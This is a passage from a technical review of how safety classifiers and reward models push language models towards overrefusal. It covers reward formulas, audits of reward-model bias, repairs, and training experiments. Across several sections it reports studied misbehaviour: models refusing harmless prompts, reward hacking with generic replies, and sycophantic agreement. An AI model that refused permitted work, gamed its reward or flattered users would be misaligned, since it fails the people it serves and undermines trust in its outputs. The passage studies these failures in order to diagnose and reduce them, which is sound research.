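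Something similar has happened with sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agrees with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed up through reinforcement learning. It was higher when the researchers trained only on pairs from a strong and a weak model than when they used only pairs that a GPT model had judged. A policy can evidently pick up a habit from how developers construct the pairs. Sycophancy differs from refusal, but this result is a reason not to blame a classifier for every habit that appears after preference training.

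There is also some evidence that a reward model's shortcuts reach the policy. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models to ignore spurious features such as length and an agreeable tone. Policies trained with the corrected reward models relied less on shortcuts, which suggests that at least part of this reliance came through the reward. Their examples are stylistic, so the result doesn't show how strongly a reward model's reliance on a cue like "kill" would affect the policy.

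### An experiment with planted cues

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how training methods respond to bad data. The researchers planted spurious patterns in training sets for arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. One version of each set had the pattern in 10 per cent of the examples and another in 90 per cent. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates the preferred response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad. They tested the resulting 162 models on more varied questions.

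The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, when 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the data is affected. It omits two instruction tasks on which most of the models scored close to zero at both levels.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Documents: answer lies late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
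| Documents: preferred reply contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: preferred reply contains a set word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Arithmetic: correct answers all lie from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Arithmetic: preferred reply contains a set word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Instructions: replies use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

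Most of the planted patterns, such as a superfluous date or word in the preferred reply, did little harm to accuracy, which sometimes rose. The exception was the task closest to refusal, where the preferred reply in every affected example was "no answer". Accuracy on that task fell by more than three quarters with SFT. With KTO, the drop varied widely between models. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 29.7 to 6.9 per cent, and the 70-billion-parameter model only from 34.1 to 31.2.

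These results probably don't show that DPO protects a model against learning to refuse, because DPO may have had little effect on the models at all. SFT ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one pass at 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on the document tasks also stayed between 28.4 and 31.1 per cent across all eight training sets, while SFT's ranged from 10.8 to 46.9, as one would expect if DPO had barely changed the models. Scores for the untrained models would show whether it had, but the results don't include them.

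On overrefusal, the study supports the modest claim that examples which reward not answering can hurt a model's performance where other spurious patterns don't. It doesn't test an inherited shortcut, because the "no answer" pattern applied to nearly all of the data, whatever the question contained, and so resembles a blanket preference for refusal. A closer test would use training examples that favor "no answer" only when the question contains a particular word, and then measure how often the model declines new questions with and without that word. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy, which also falls when a model answers wrongly.

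### The classifier's score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers often want the policy to earn more reward without moving far from the model they started with, the reference model. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The policy that maximises the result is

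π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

Here π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the reference model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, and Z(*x*) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

Suppose that the reference model refuses 5 per cent of harmless prompts containing "kill", and that a classifier's mistake lowers the reward of every answer to these prompts by *d*. Refusals and answers otherwise receive the same reward. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(*d*/β). The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With β at 0.1 and *d* at 0.2, they rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the policy refuses 28 per cent of these prompts. With *d* at 0.5, the factor is about 148 and the policy refuses 89 per cent. The classifier can cause the rise to 28 per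 cent without rejecting any answers, just by lowering their safety scores from 0.95 to 0.75.

The same formula underlies DPO, which adjusts the policy as if the preference labels came from a Bradley-Terry reward. In the earlier example, the labeller with the "kill" error gave the apology a lead of 1.05, so with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would refuse more than 99.9 per cent of those prompts. Actual runs stop well before the optimum, so such figures show the direction and strength of the pressure towards refusal, not what a trained model will do.

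The example also assumes that all answers lose the same amount of reward. This fits a guard that reacts to "kill" in the prompt, since the policy can't avoid the penalty by rephrasing its reply. But if the guard reacts only to the `kill` command in the answer, the policy can recommend closing the program from the task manager instead. Suppose half of the answers lose 0.5 and the other half lose nothing. The optimal policy then refuses 9.5 per cent of the prompts, not 89, because nearly all of the probability lost by the flagged answers moves to the unflagged ones. Cues in prompts should therefore cause more overrefusal than cues in responses.

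Another assumption is that training finds the optimum for each prompt separately. A real policy generalises, so what it learns on one "kill" prompt affects its responses to others. It also learns only from responses it generates. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A policy that refuses 5 per cent of the time will produce at least one refusal in 56 per cent of groups of 16. If it refuses one time in a thousand, that falls to 1.6 per cent, and most groups contain no refusal for the guard's error to reinforce. A policy that almost never refuses harmless prompts may therefore be slow to learn the error.

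GRPO can also exaggerate small errors. The original version divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers earn the same reward and one refusal earns *d* more, the refusal gets a normalised score of √15, about 3.9, whether *d* is 0.5 or 0.005. Variation from other parts of the reward would dilute this effect. *Olmo 3* drops the division because dividing inflates the influence of prompts on which rewards barely differ.

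A β of 0.1 is large compared with the values in some recent work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for the first stage of its reasoning model's reinforcement learning and says that the second stage kept most of the settings. With that value, a *d* of 0.005 would in theory raise refusals from 5 to 89 per cent. In the first stage, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Under the formula, each replacement allows the odds of refusal to rise by another factor of exp(*d*/β), so a persistent error can compound.

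*Olmo 3* removes the KL term, and its developers found that this didn't lead to over-optimisation. However, most of their rewards check mathematics, code or explicit constraints, which are harder to misjudge than harm. Without a strong penalty, it becomes important to limit how long training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward.

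### What a helpfulness reward changes

If answering also receives a helpfulness bonus of *h*, refusal's advantage falls from *d* to *d* − *h*. The table continues the example with β = 0.1 and a reference model that refuses 5 per cent of the time.

| Reward lost by answering (*d*) | Refusals with no bonus | Refusals with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 1.9% |
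| 0.3 | 51% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 28% |

A bonus larger than *d* brings refusals below their starting rate, while a smaller one leaves some of the classifier's error in place. With *d* at 0.5, the policy still refuses 28 per cent of harmless "kill" prompts but only 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts without the cue. The bonus has removed the general drift towards refusal but left a large gap between the two kinds of prompt, which a developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could easily miss.

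This calculation adds the bonus to the safety score. Many real designs give credit for helpfulness only when the classifier accepts the answer, so a false alarm also removes the bonus. The hybrid reward in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* works this way. A separate model scores helpfulness, and that score becomes the reward, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for responses that the guard flags as unsafe. An accepted answer will normally score higher than a refusal, which counters reward asymmetry, and the design prevented the near-total refusal that the Qwen Team saw when the guard's verdict was the only reward. But if the guard flags every answer to the Python question, an answer scores at most −10 while a refusal can score −5, so the policy should still learn to refuse.

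Whether answering gets a higher reward than refusing depends on how often the guard errs. Suppose an answer scores 0 for helpfulness if the guard accepts it, and the guard wrongly flags a share *q* of answers at random. The average reward for answering is then −10*q*, which is higher than the −5 for refusing as long as *q* is below one half. If an accepted answer scores 5, the limit rises to two thirds. A hybrid reward therefore still favors answering when the guard is fairly unreliable, and favors refusing only where the guard is wrong most of the time, which a strong shortcut causes.

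OpenAI has moved from judging whether the model should refuse to judging what it writes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity and rewards helpfulness in outputs that comply with the policy, instead of basing the reward on whether the model correctly refused. A mild false alarm should then lower an answer's reward less than an outright rejection would. In principle, the harmfulness of the prompt also matters less, but it still has some effect because each prompt has a safety category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", which determines the rules that define a safe output. A wrong category could still lead to the use of rules that don't fit the request.

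Sometimes safety and helpfulness rewards apply to different prompts. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each general query belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and received the corresponding reward. The safety model would never score responses to a harmless "kill" prompt in the helpfulness set. If the prompt were in the safety set, a useful answer would earn no extra reward. How prompts are assigned to the sets may therefore matter as much as the reward model's accuracy.

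*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) also splits its prompts but gives the harmless ones a separate reward. The judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that a response is harmful or that it is a refusal. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability of harm. On borderline and general prompts, which make up 60 per cent of the training pool, it is 1 minus the probability of refusal, and one variant adds a helpfulness score. The researchers don't use the probability of harm to reward answers to prompts they consider harmless, so a bias against "kill" in that probability couldn't lower the reward for the Python answer.

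In a test on human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and did not confidently flag any harmless ones. This suggests that using a classifier as a reward doesn't inevitably cause overrefusal. However, the reward uses the probability itself, so if a design applied the harm question to every prompt, even a less confident error on a harmless answer would lower its reward.

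Lee and colleagues list similar, earlier methods. Safe RLHF (2024) trained a reward model and a separate cost model, so that harm had its own score. Rule Based Rewards (2024) had a language model grade safety with rules that developers could combine. Both make the classifier's contribution easier to isolate than a single reward model does. If a harmless answer loses reward, a developer can check whether the cost model or a particular rule caused the drop.

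Newer pipelines can make the source harder to find. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models, then training one final model to match their probabilities on text that the final model generates. If a faulty reward taught one of the specialists to refuse "kill" prompts, the final model could learn this from the specialist without training on the faulty reward itself.

DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Instead, the policy grades responses using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answers together. If the policy already associates "kill" with harm, that association may affect both its grades and its answers.

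## What audits find in safety reward models

A reward model trained on a classifier's labels may copy the classifier's errors, correct some of them or add new ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal which errors the reward model makes, so audits look for specific ones. An auditor can edit a text and compare the reward model's scores before and after, search labelled data for patterns that predict the preferred response, or examine the reward model's internal activations.

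### Counterfactual edits

In a counterfactual edit, the auditor changes one feature of a prompt-response pair and measures how much the reward changes. Changing only one feature is difficult because a language model that makes an answer vaguer may also tidy its grammar, which may itself affect the reward. To address this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. The auditor compares the two rewrites, which are both in the rewriting model's style.

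The study uses 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It measures skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its preference differs from the majority of three human judges. On sycophancy, the reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, but often on different pairs, so miscalibration was still 40.6 per cent.

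Average miscalibration over the five features was 39.4 per cent. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. All four reward models in the study were trained on the Skywork collection, a mix of preference datasets that includes WildGuard data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the collection, the labels favoured the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one response contained it. Bharadwaj's team suggests that reward models amplify slight imbalances like this one.

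Part of that amplification may come from the measure. Skew counts wins regardless of their size, so if the responses in each pair have the same content, a bonus of 0.01 for jargon would decide every pair and give a skew of 100 per cent. But the size of a lead matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a lead of 0.01 raises the odds of a response by only about 10 per cent. An audit meant to predict overrefusal would need to report score differences as well as win rates.

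*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several of these biases persist in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. On questions that a model could rank correctly unaided, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

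Neither study tested refusal, so neither gives direct evidence about overrefusal, but two biases that Fein and colleagues found could contribute to it. Some newer reward models, whose developers tried to stop them rewarding length, now penalise it and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The same bias would favour a one-line refusal over a page of instructions. Rewards also vary with how typical a response is of a particular language model. The correlation is only about 0.1 on average, but it reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Since safety datasets often take refusals from one kind of model and harmful answers from another, a reward model could come to favour refusals partly for their style. Neither bias depends on a word like "kill" in the prompt, so each would look like a reward asymmetry.

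To test a reward model for the "kill" error, an auditor would edit the prompt and keep the two replies fixed. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, because preference training only fixes the difference between responses to the same prompt. The useful quantity is the change in the answer's lead over the apology:

shift = [*r*(kill, answer) − *r*(kill, apology)] − [*r*(stop, answer) − *r*(stop, apology)]

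In the earlier example of a biased labeller, the answer led the apology by 2.2 on prompts without "kill" but trailed it by 1.05 on prompts with the word, a shift of −3.25. A reward model that favours all refusals equally would show a shift near zero, however strong its preference.

### Searching labelled data for patterns

An edit can only test a feature that the auditor has thought of. A statistical search starts from labelled examples and lists patterns associated with each label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "sorry" or "apologies". The method runs every program over the data and keeps a pattern only if its link to a label is statistically significant and replicates on a separate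 set of examples.

The strength of the link is an odds ratio: the odds that a response is the preferred one if it has the pattern, divided by the odds if it doesn't. The minimum is 1.5. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the right response. In its safety subset 61 patterns passed, including these:

| Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share of matches with that label |
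|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about personal information, response with a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Response opens with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 15.6 | 78% |
| "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 67% |
| Numerals in the response | Rejected | 2.38 | 82% |
| Eight or more line breaks | Rejected | 2.01 | 82% |

Of the responses with apologetic words, 89 per cent are chosen, so the odds are about 8 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 25.5 gives odds of about 0.32 to 1 for the remaining responses, which means only 24 per cent of them are chosen. It's safer to read the odds ratio of 161 as a sign of a very strong association than as a measurement, because the search accepts patterns that match as few as five examples. Every matching response was also chosen, so the plain odds ratio would be infinite, and 161 presumably reflects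 a correction for the zero count of rejected responses.

All these numbers describe the benchmark's labels. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model in this part of their work, so the results don't show that any reward model has learned to favour apologies.

Their experiments on ordinary text classifiers suggest that a model may not rely on a pattern even when it is strongly associated with a label in the data. They edited each pattern out of the text and checked whether the prediction changed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten strongest patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither clearly relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, although that test had only 27 edited examples. On two sentiment datasets, the odds ratios averaged about 5, but none of the 13 testable patterns had a measurable effect.

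Ravuru and Srivastava explain the sentiment result by pointing out that a word like "excellent" isn't spurious, because it is part of what makes a review positive. Refusal is similar, since refusing is usually the right response to a harmful prompt. The link between refusing and being chosen is a fault only if it extends to harmless prompts, and the published list doesn't separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. The patterns associated with rejected responses are harder to justify. Numerals and line breaks are common in all kinds of step-by-step instructions, and a good answer to the Python question would probably contain both.

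The labels still matter to anyone who uses the benchmark to choose a reward model, because a model that simply scores apologies higher could do well on the safety subset.

This kind of search misses features that a short program can't express, such as tone or topic. It also picks up some accidental correlations. In another subset of RewardBench 2, the names of Harry Potter houses predicted the chosen response with an odds ratio of 3.6, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to annotation noise.

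*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a stricter filter that does involve a reward model. The method samples 50 preference pairs and generates candidate explanations for each difference in score. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with the human preference on that pair and edits in both directions support the explanation. The first condition would screen out correct refusals of harmful prompts, where people and the reward model agree. But this condition depends on human preferences. If a classifier supplied the reference labels instead, an error that the reward model had copied from it would count as agreement, and the filter would discard the explanation.

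### Features inside a reward model

A reward model represents each piece of text internally as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Most of these numbers take part in representing many different things, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds this activity from a much longer list of features, of which only a few may be active at once. The features tend to be easier to read. One might respond mainly to text about privacy and another to insults. In the version that matters here,

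z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the reward model's activity, z holds the strengths of the features, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The two matrices W and the offset b are learned, with the aim of making the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs from WildGuardMix and the safety preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at a time.

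To find the features that matter for safety, the researchers compared chosen and rejected responses. Each feature gets a contrastive score

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is its total activity over the chosen responses, h⁻ its total over the rejected ones, and C the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 2/104, or about 0.02, so C keeps features that hardly ever fire from topping the list. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

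They also checked that one of these features affects the reward. Feature 3389 responds to refusals of harmful activities and to text that discourages violence or hate speech. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is better evidence about a reward model's behaviour than a pattern in its labels. But ordinary chat rarely calls for a refusal, so the comparison doesn't test needless refusals of borderline prompts, which matter most for overrefusal.

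The filter discards features unrelated to safety, which would probably include one for numerals or line breaks. But a feature that responds to the word "kill" in any context might well get a 5, because violence looks relevant to safety. The method would then list a spurious feature as a safety feature.

One feature, 11702, suggests that these reward models can also represent excessive caution. It responds to text that urges people to avoid violence and harm, yet it is more active in rejected responses than in chosen ones. In one of its example pairs, a user wants tips for a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen response gives them, and the rejected one declines because backstabbing is "not a safe or positive activity to encourage". So at least some labels in the training data penalise needless refusals.

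### Removing noisy pairs

Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to clean the training data. They scored each response by subtracting the activity of its unsafe features from that of its safe features, then dividing by the response's length. They scored each pair by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, so a low score means the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

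| Pairs removed | 1B model, lowest-scoring | 1B model, random | 3B model, lowest-scoring | 3B model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 93.1 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Removing 4 per cent worked best, with gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary chat also rose by more than a point. These gains are modest compared with the variation between runs. With random removal alone, the smaller model's score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0.

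The effect of filtering on overrefusal depends on which pairs are removed. Some low-scoring pairs are labelling errors, such as one in which the chosen response explains how to use another person's information without getting caught. Others are labelled correctly. In one, which scores −1.39, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the chosen response gives writing advice while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning anybody. Another, about making an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, prefers an answer to a refusal and scores −3.94. Pairs like these teach a reward model to prefer answers on borderline prompts, and a filter that deletes the lowest-scoring pairs could remove them along with the errors. Not all of them are at risk, since the *Dark Souls* pair scores +2.66. The results combine all safety prompts into one number, so they can't show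 whether the cleaned reward models became more favourable to needless refusals.

### Repairs to the reward model

Most published fixes address length or style. Bharadwaj and colleagues take a training pair in which neither response has the unwanted feature, rewrite the rejected response to include it, and add the new pair to the training data. This gives the reward model examples in which only the rejected response has the feature. Nvidia does much the same for refusal, with pairs for safe prompts in which an ordinary response is preferred to a deliberate refusal.

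Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity and leave its weights alone. To correct for length, they average the activity on verbose answers, subtract the average on concise ones, and scale the result to get a direction *p*. They then remove the part of the activity *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

With α at 1, this removes the whole component.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with identical content, one with headings, bold type and other formatting and the other in plain text. Ten features responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. The method sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response, which requires no further training.

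| Repair | Target | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Five features, including length and jargon | Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5% | Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6 to 44.4% on sycophancy |
| Removed direction (Fein and colleagues) | Length | Average correlation of reward with length, within a prompt, fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3% |
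| Zeroed features (Sun and colleagues) | Formatting | Accuracy rose by 7.3 points where the wrong answer had the better formatting | Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the right answer had it |

The last row shows a trade-off like the one in repairs to guards. Good formatting had helped the reward models judge the easy pairs correctly, so removing its influence lowered their accuracy on those pairs. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly in all six main reward models, by 0.8 points on average.

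These methods would probably not work as well on refusal. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy in the same way as length, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Refusal, like agreement, is right in some cases and wrong in others, so removing a general "refusal" direction would probably lower the reward for both correct and incorrect refusals. The method needs to remove the link between refusal and an irrelevant cue in the prompt.

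Formatting is also an unusually shallow cue. Sun and colleagues found its features mostly in layers 1 to 3 of the reward model, and their ready-made autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity well only up to layer 9. Shi and colleagues found their safety features about three quarters of the way through the network. The test in *SteerRM* that comes closest to refusal wording is on politeness. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and the repair raised it to 66.0.

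Two other recent repairs have similar targets. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and changes only the final weights that turn the model's activations into a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five stylistic biases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses refusal by averaging the reward on harmless prompts with that of a judge that discourages refusing, but it doesn't repair the reward model itself.

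### Training that avoids shortcuts

Ye and colleagues instead stop the reward model from learning the shortcut by building invariance to spurious features into the training objective. This also improved accuracy on several kinds of data unlike the training set.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a method can separate genuine reasons for a preference from spurious ones. The first result assumes that developers can observe a marker of the spurious feature, such as response length. The method then keeps only the information that is statistically independent of the marker. This suits length better than violent words, because violent words are some evidence of harm and a strict version of the method would discard that evidence.

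The second result needs several labellers but no marker. If all of them respond to the genuine reasons, and no spurious feature influences them all, then what they have in common identifies the genuine part (the proof also makes some technical assumptions). When one guard classifier labels all the data, its shortcut influences every label, and nothing in the labels distinguishes the shortcut from a real reason. Adding more guards would help only if some lacked the shortcut, which is uncertain when many guards learn from overlapping data.

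### From the reward model back to a classifier

No published audit appears to trace a reward model's bias to the labels of a named safety classifier. Bharadwaj and colleagues connect biases to preference labels, but those labels come from a mixed collection and the biases concern style. In a benchmark, Ravuru and Srivastava found a strong link between whether a response refuses and whether it is chosen, but their finding did not involve a reward model.

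The work of Shi and colleagues is closest in subject, since their reward models were trained partly on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the WildGuard classifier. The reward models are therefore better seen as sharing training data with the classifier than as learning from it. Feng and colleagues found a label imbalance in that dataset, and a classifier and a reward model could each pick up a preference for refusal wording from it. Their errors would then match even though neither had learned from the other.

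Biases can also come from a reward model's base language model, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training pipeline but start from different base models. They favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24, 31 and 43 per cent of cases. Model size may explain part of the spread, but the first two both have 8 billion parameters. A bias against answering "kill" prompts could therefore predate any safety label. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, could help to separate these sources. Developers could check more directly by training the same base model twice on the same pairs, with labels from a different guard each time, and comparing the shift on the "kill" and "stop" prompts.

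## Experiments that train a model against a safety classifier

The most direct way to measure a classifier's effect on a model is to use its score as the reward and count refusals before and after training. Three recent experiments have done this, and in two of them the refusal rate changed by tens of percentage points. But in all three, the developers applied the harm score only to prompts they had listed as harmful. A classifier that flagged every answer to the Python question could not have lowered the reward for those answers unless the developers had mistakenly listed the question as harmful. Most of the overrefusal in these experiments therefore needs another explanation.

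### Rewards that favour refusal

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the simplest of the three experiments. The developers trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first ("thinking"), with their own guard as the only source of reward. As described earlier, the reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe" and 0 otherwise, so a "controversial" label also scored 0. All the training prompts came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak. Qwen3-4B first wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the developers dropped prompts for which all eight were safe or none were, because these would have taught the model little. That left 13,700 examples for training with thinking and 6,700 without.

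A second run used the hybrid reward, the helpfulness score capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses.

WildGuard judged the results below, so the guard used in training had no part in the grading. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusals, no thinking | Refusals, thinking | Safe responses, no thinking | Safe responses, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 12.9 | 6.5 | 64.7 | 59.0 |
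| Guard as sole reward | 96.6 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 5.3 | 6.2 | 98.1 | 97.4 |

The test set holds 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so most of the refusals were correct and these rates don't measure overrefusal. Still, if the rates cover all 2,210 prompts, they put a lower limit on overrefusal for the guard-only model. Without thinking, it complied with about 75 prompts. Even if all of those were benign, it refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64 per cent. With thinking, the lower limit is about half. The hybrid figures don't give a useful lower limit, because 5.3 per cent is about 117 refusals, which could include none of the benign prompts or more than half of them.

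The guard-only run is good evidence that reward asymmetry contributes to overrefusal, because refusing always earned the maximum reward and the model refused almost everything. Generalisation also played a part, since refusing was acceptable on the training prompts and the model extended it to benign prompts that were not used in training. A shortcut inherited from the guard probably contributed little, since the guard never scored an answer to a benign prompt.

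The hybrid run supports the same conclusion. It kept the same guard but lowered the reward for refusing, and refusals dropped by about 90 points. As calculated earlier, this reward favours refusing only where the guard is wrong most of the time. The model ended up refusing about one prompt in twenty, so the guard must have accepted most of its safe replies to harmful prompts. This is mildly surprising, because Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was much more likely to flag a safe response when the prompt looked unsafe.

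The guard-only formula requires a "safe" label, while the hybrid formula penalises an "unsafe" one. If "controversial" replies escaped the hybrid formula's safety penalty, part of the drop in refusals came from this more lenient use of the guard, not from the penalty for refusing. WildGuard may also overestimate safety. A much larger Qwen model, grading the same responses, put the hybrid model's safety at 86.5 per cent without thinking and 83.4 per cent with it.

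A reward can favour refusal without any classifier in it, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found. Their models receive an image and a question, and should answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. The reward uses the risk label already attached to each item, and a list of phrases such as "I cannot" decides whether a response is a refusal. The researchers chose the values by hand:

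| Label of the item | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

On items labelled benign, this reward favours answering, so it may not be obvious why it would cause overrefusal. The problem is that the model doesn't see the label. Suppose it judges that an item is risky with probability *p* and benign otherwise. Its expected reward is then

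refusing: 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) = 4.5*p* − 1.5

answering: −3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 − 4.5*p*

Refusing gets a higher expected reward than answering whenever *p* is above one third, so training should lead the model to refuse many items that are probably benign. In the training set without ambiguous items, 234 of the 649 items (36 per cent) were risky. A model that ignored the image and the question would therefore get slightly more reward by always refusing than by always answering. The reward also deducts 0.01 per word, so a 100-word answer loses 0.9 more than a ten-word refusal, which lowers the threshold for refusing from 33 to 23 per cent.

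Yao and colleagues used a large vision-language model to judge their models' outputs. It classed 42.6 per cent of outputs from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, as reward hacking, a category that includes needless refusals but also generic and irrelevant replies. The rate fell to 18.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Size may help because, by the calculation above, a model that can tell risky items from benign ones has fewer cases in which *p* is near the threshold. When the researchers added ambiguous items, for which refusing earns more reward than answering, the smallest model's rate rose to 48.1 per cent.

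Some of these failures might have been present before reinforcement learning. To check, the researchers looked only at outputs that the reward scored higher than the starting model's output for the same item. In several settings, hacking was more common among these outputs than overall. The reward therefore reinforced new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

This experiment is one of the clearest examples of reward asymmetry in the literature. A language model assigned the risk labels before training, so the data could contain labelling errors, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them. The asymmetry was deliberate, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary pipelines, whose designers are trying to avoid it.

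The repaired reward in the same study lowers the reward for refusing ambiguous items from +2.0 to −0.2 and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. On data without ambiguous items, hacking fell to 25.5 per cent for the smallest model and 11.9 per cent for the largest. The reward values for risky and benign items also changed, but those changes alone would move the threshold only from 33 to 36 per cent. Most of the improvement on these items probably comes from the points for using words from a reference answer, because a refusal shares few words with a good answer to a benign question.

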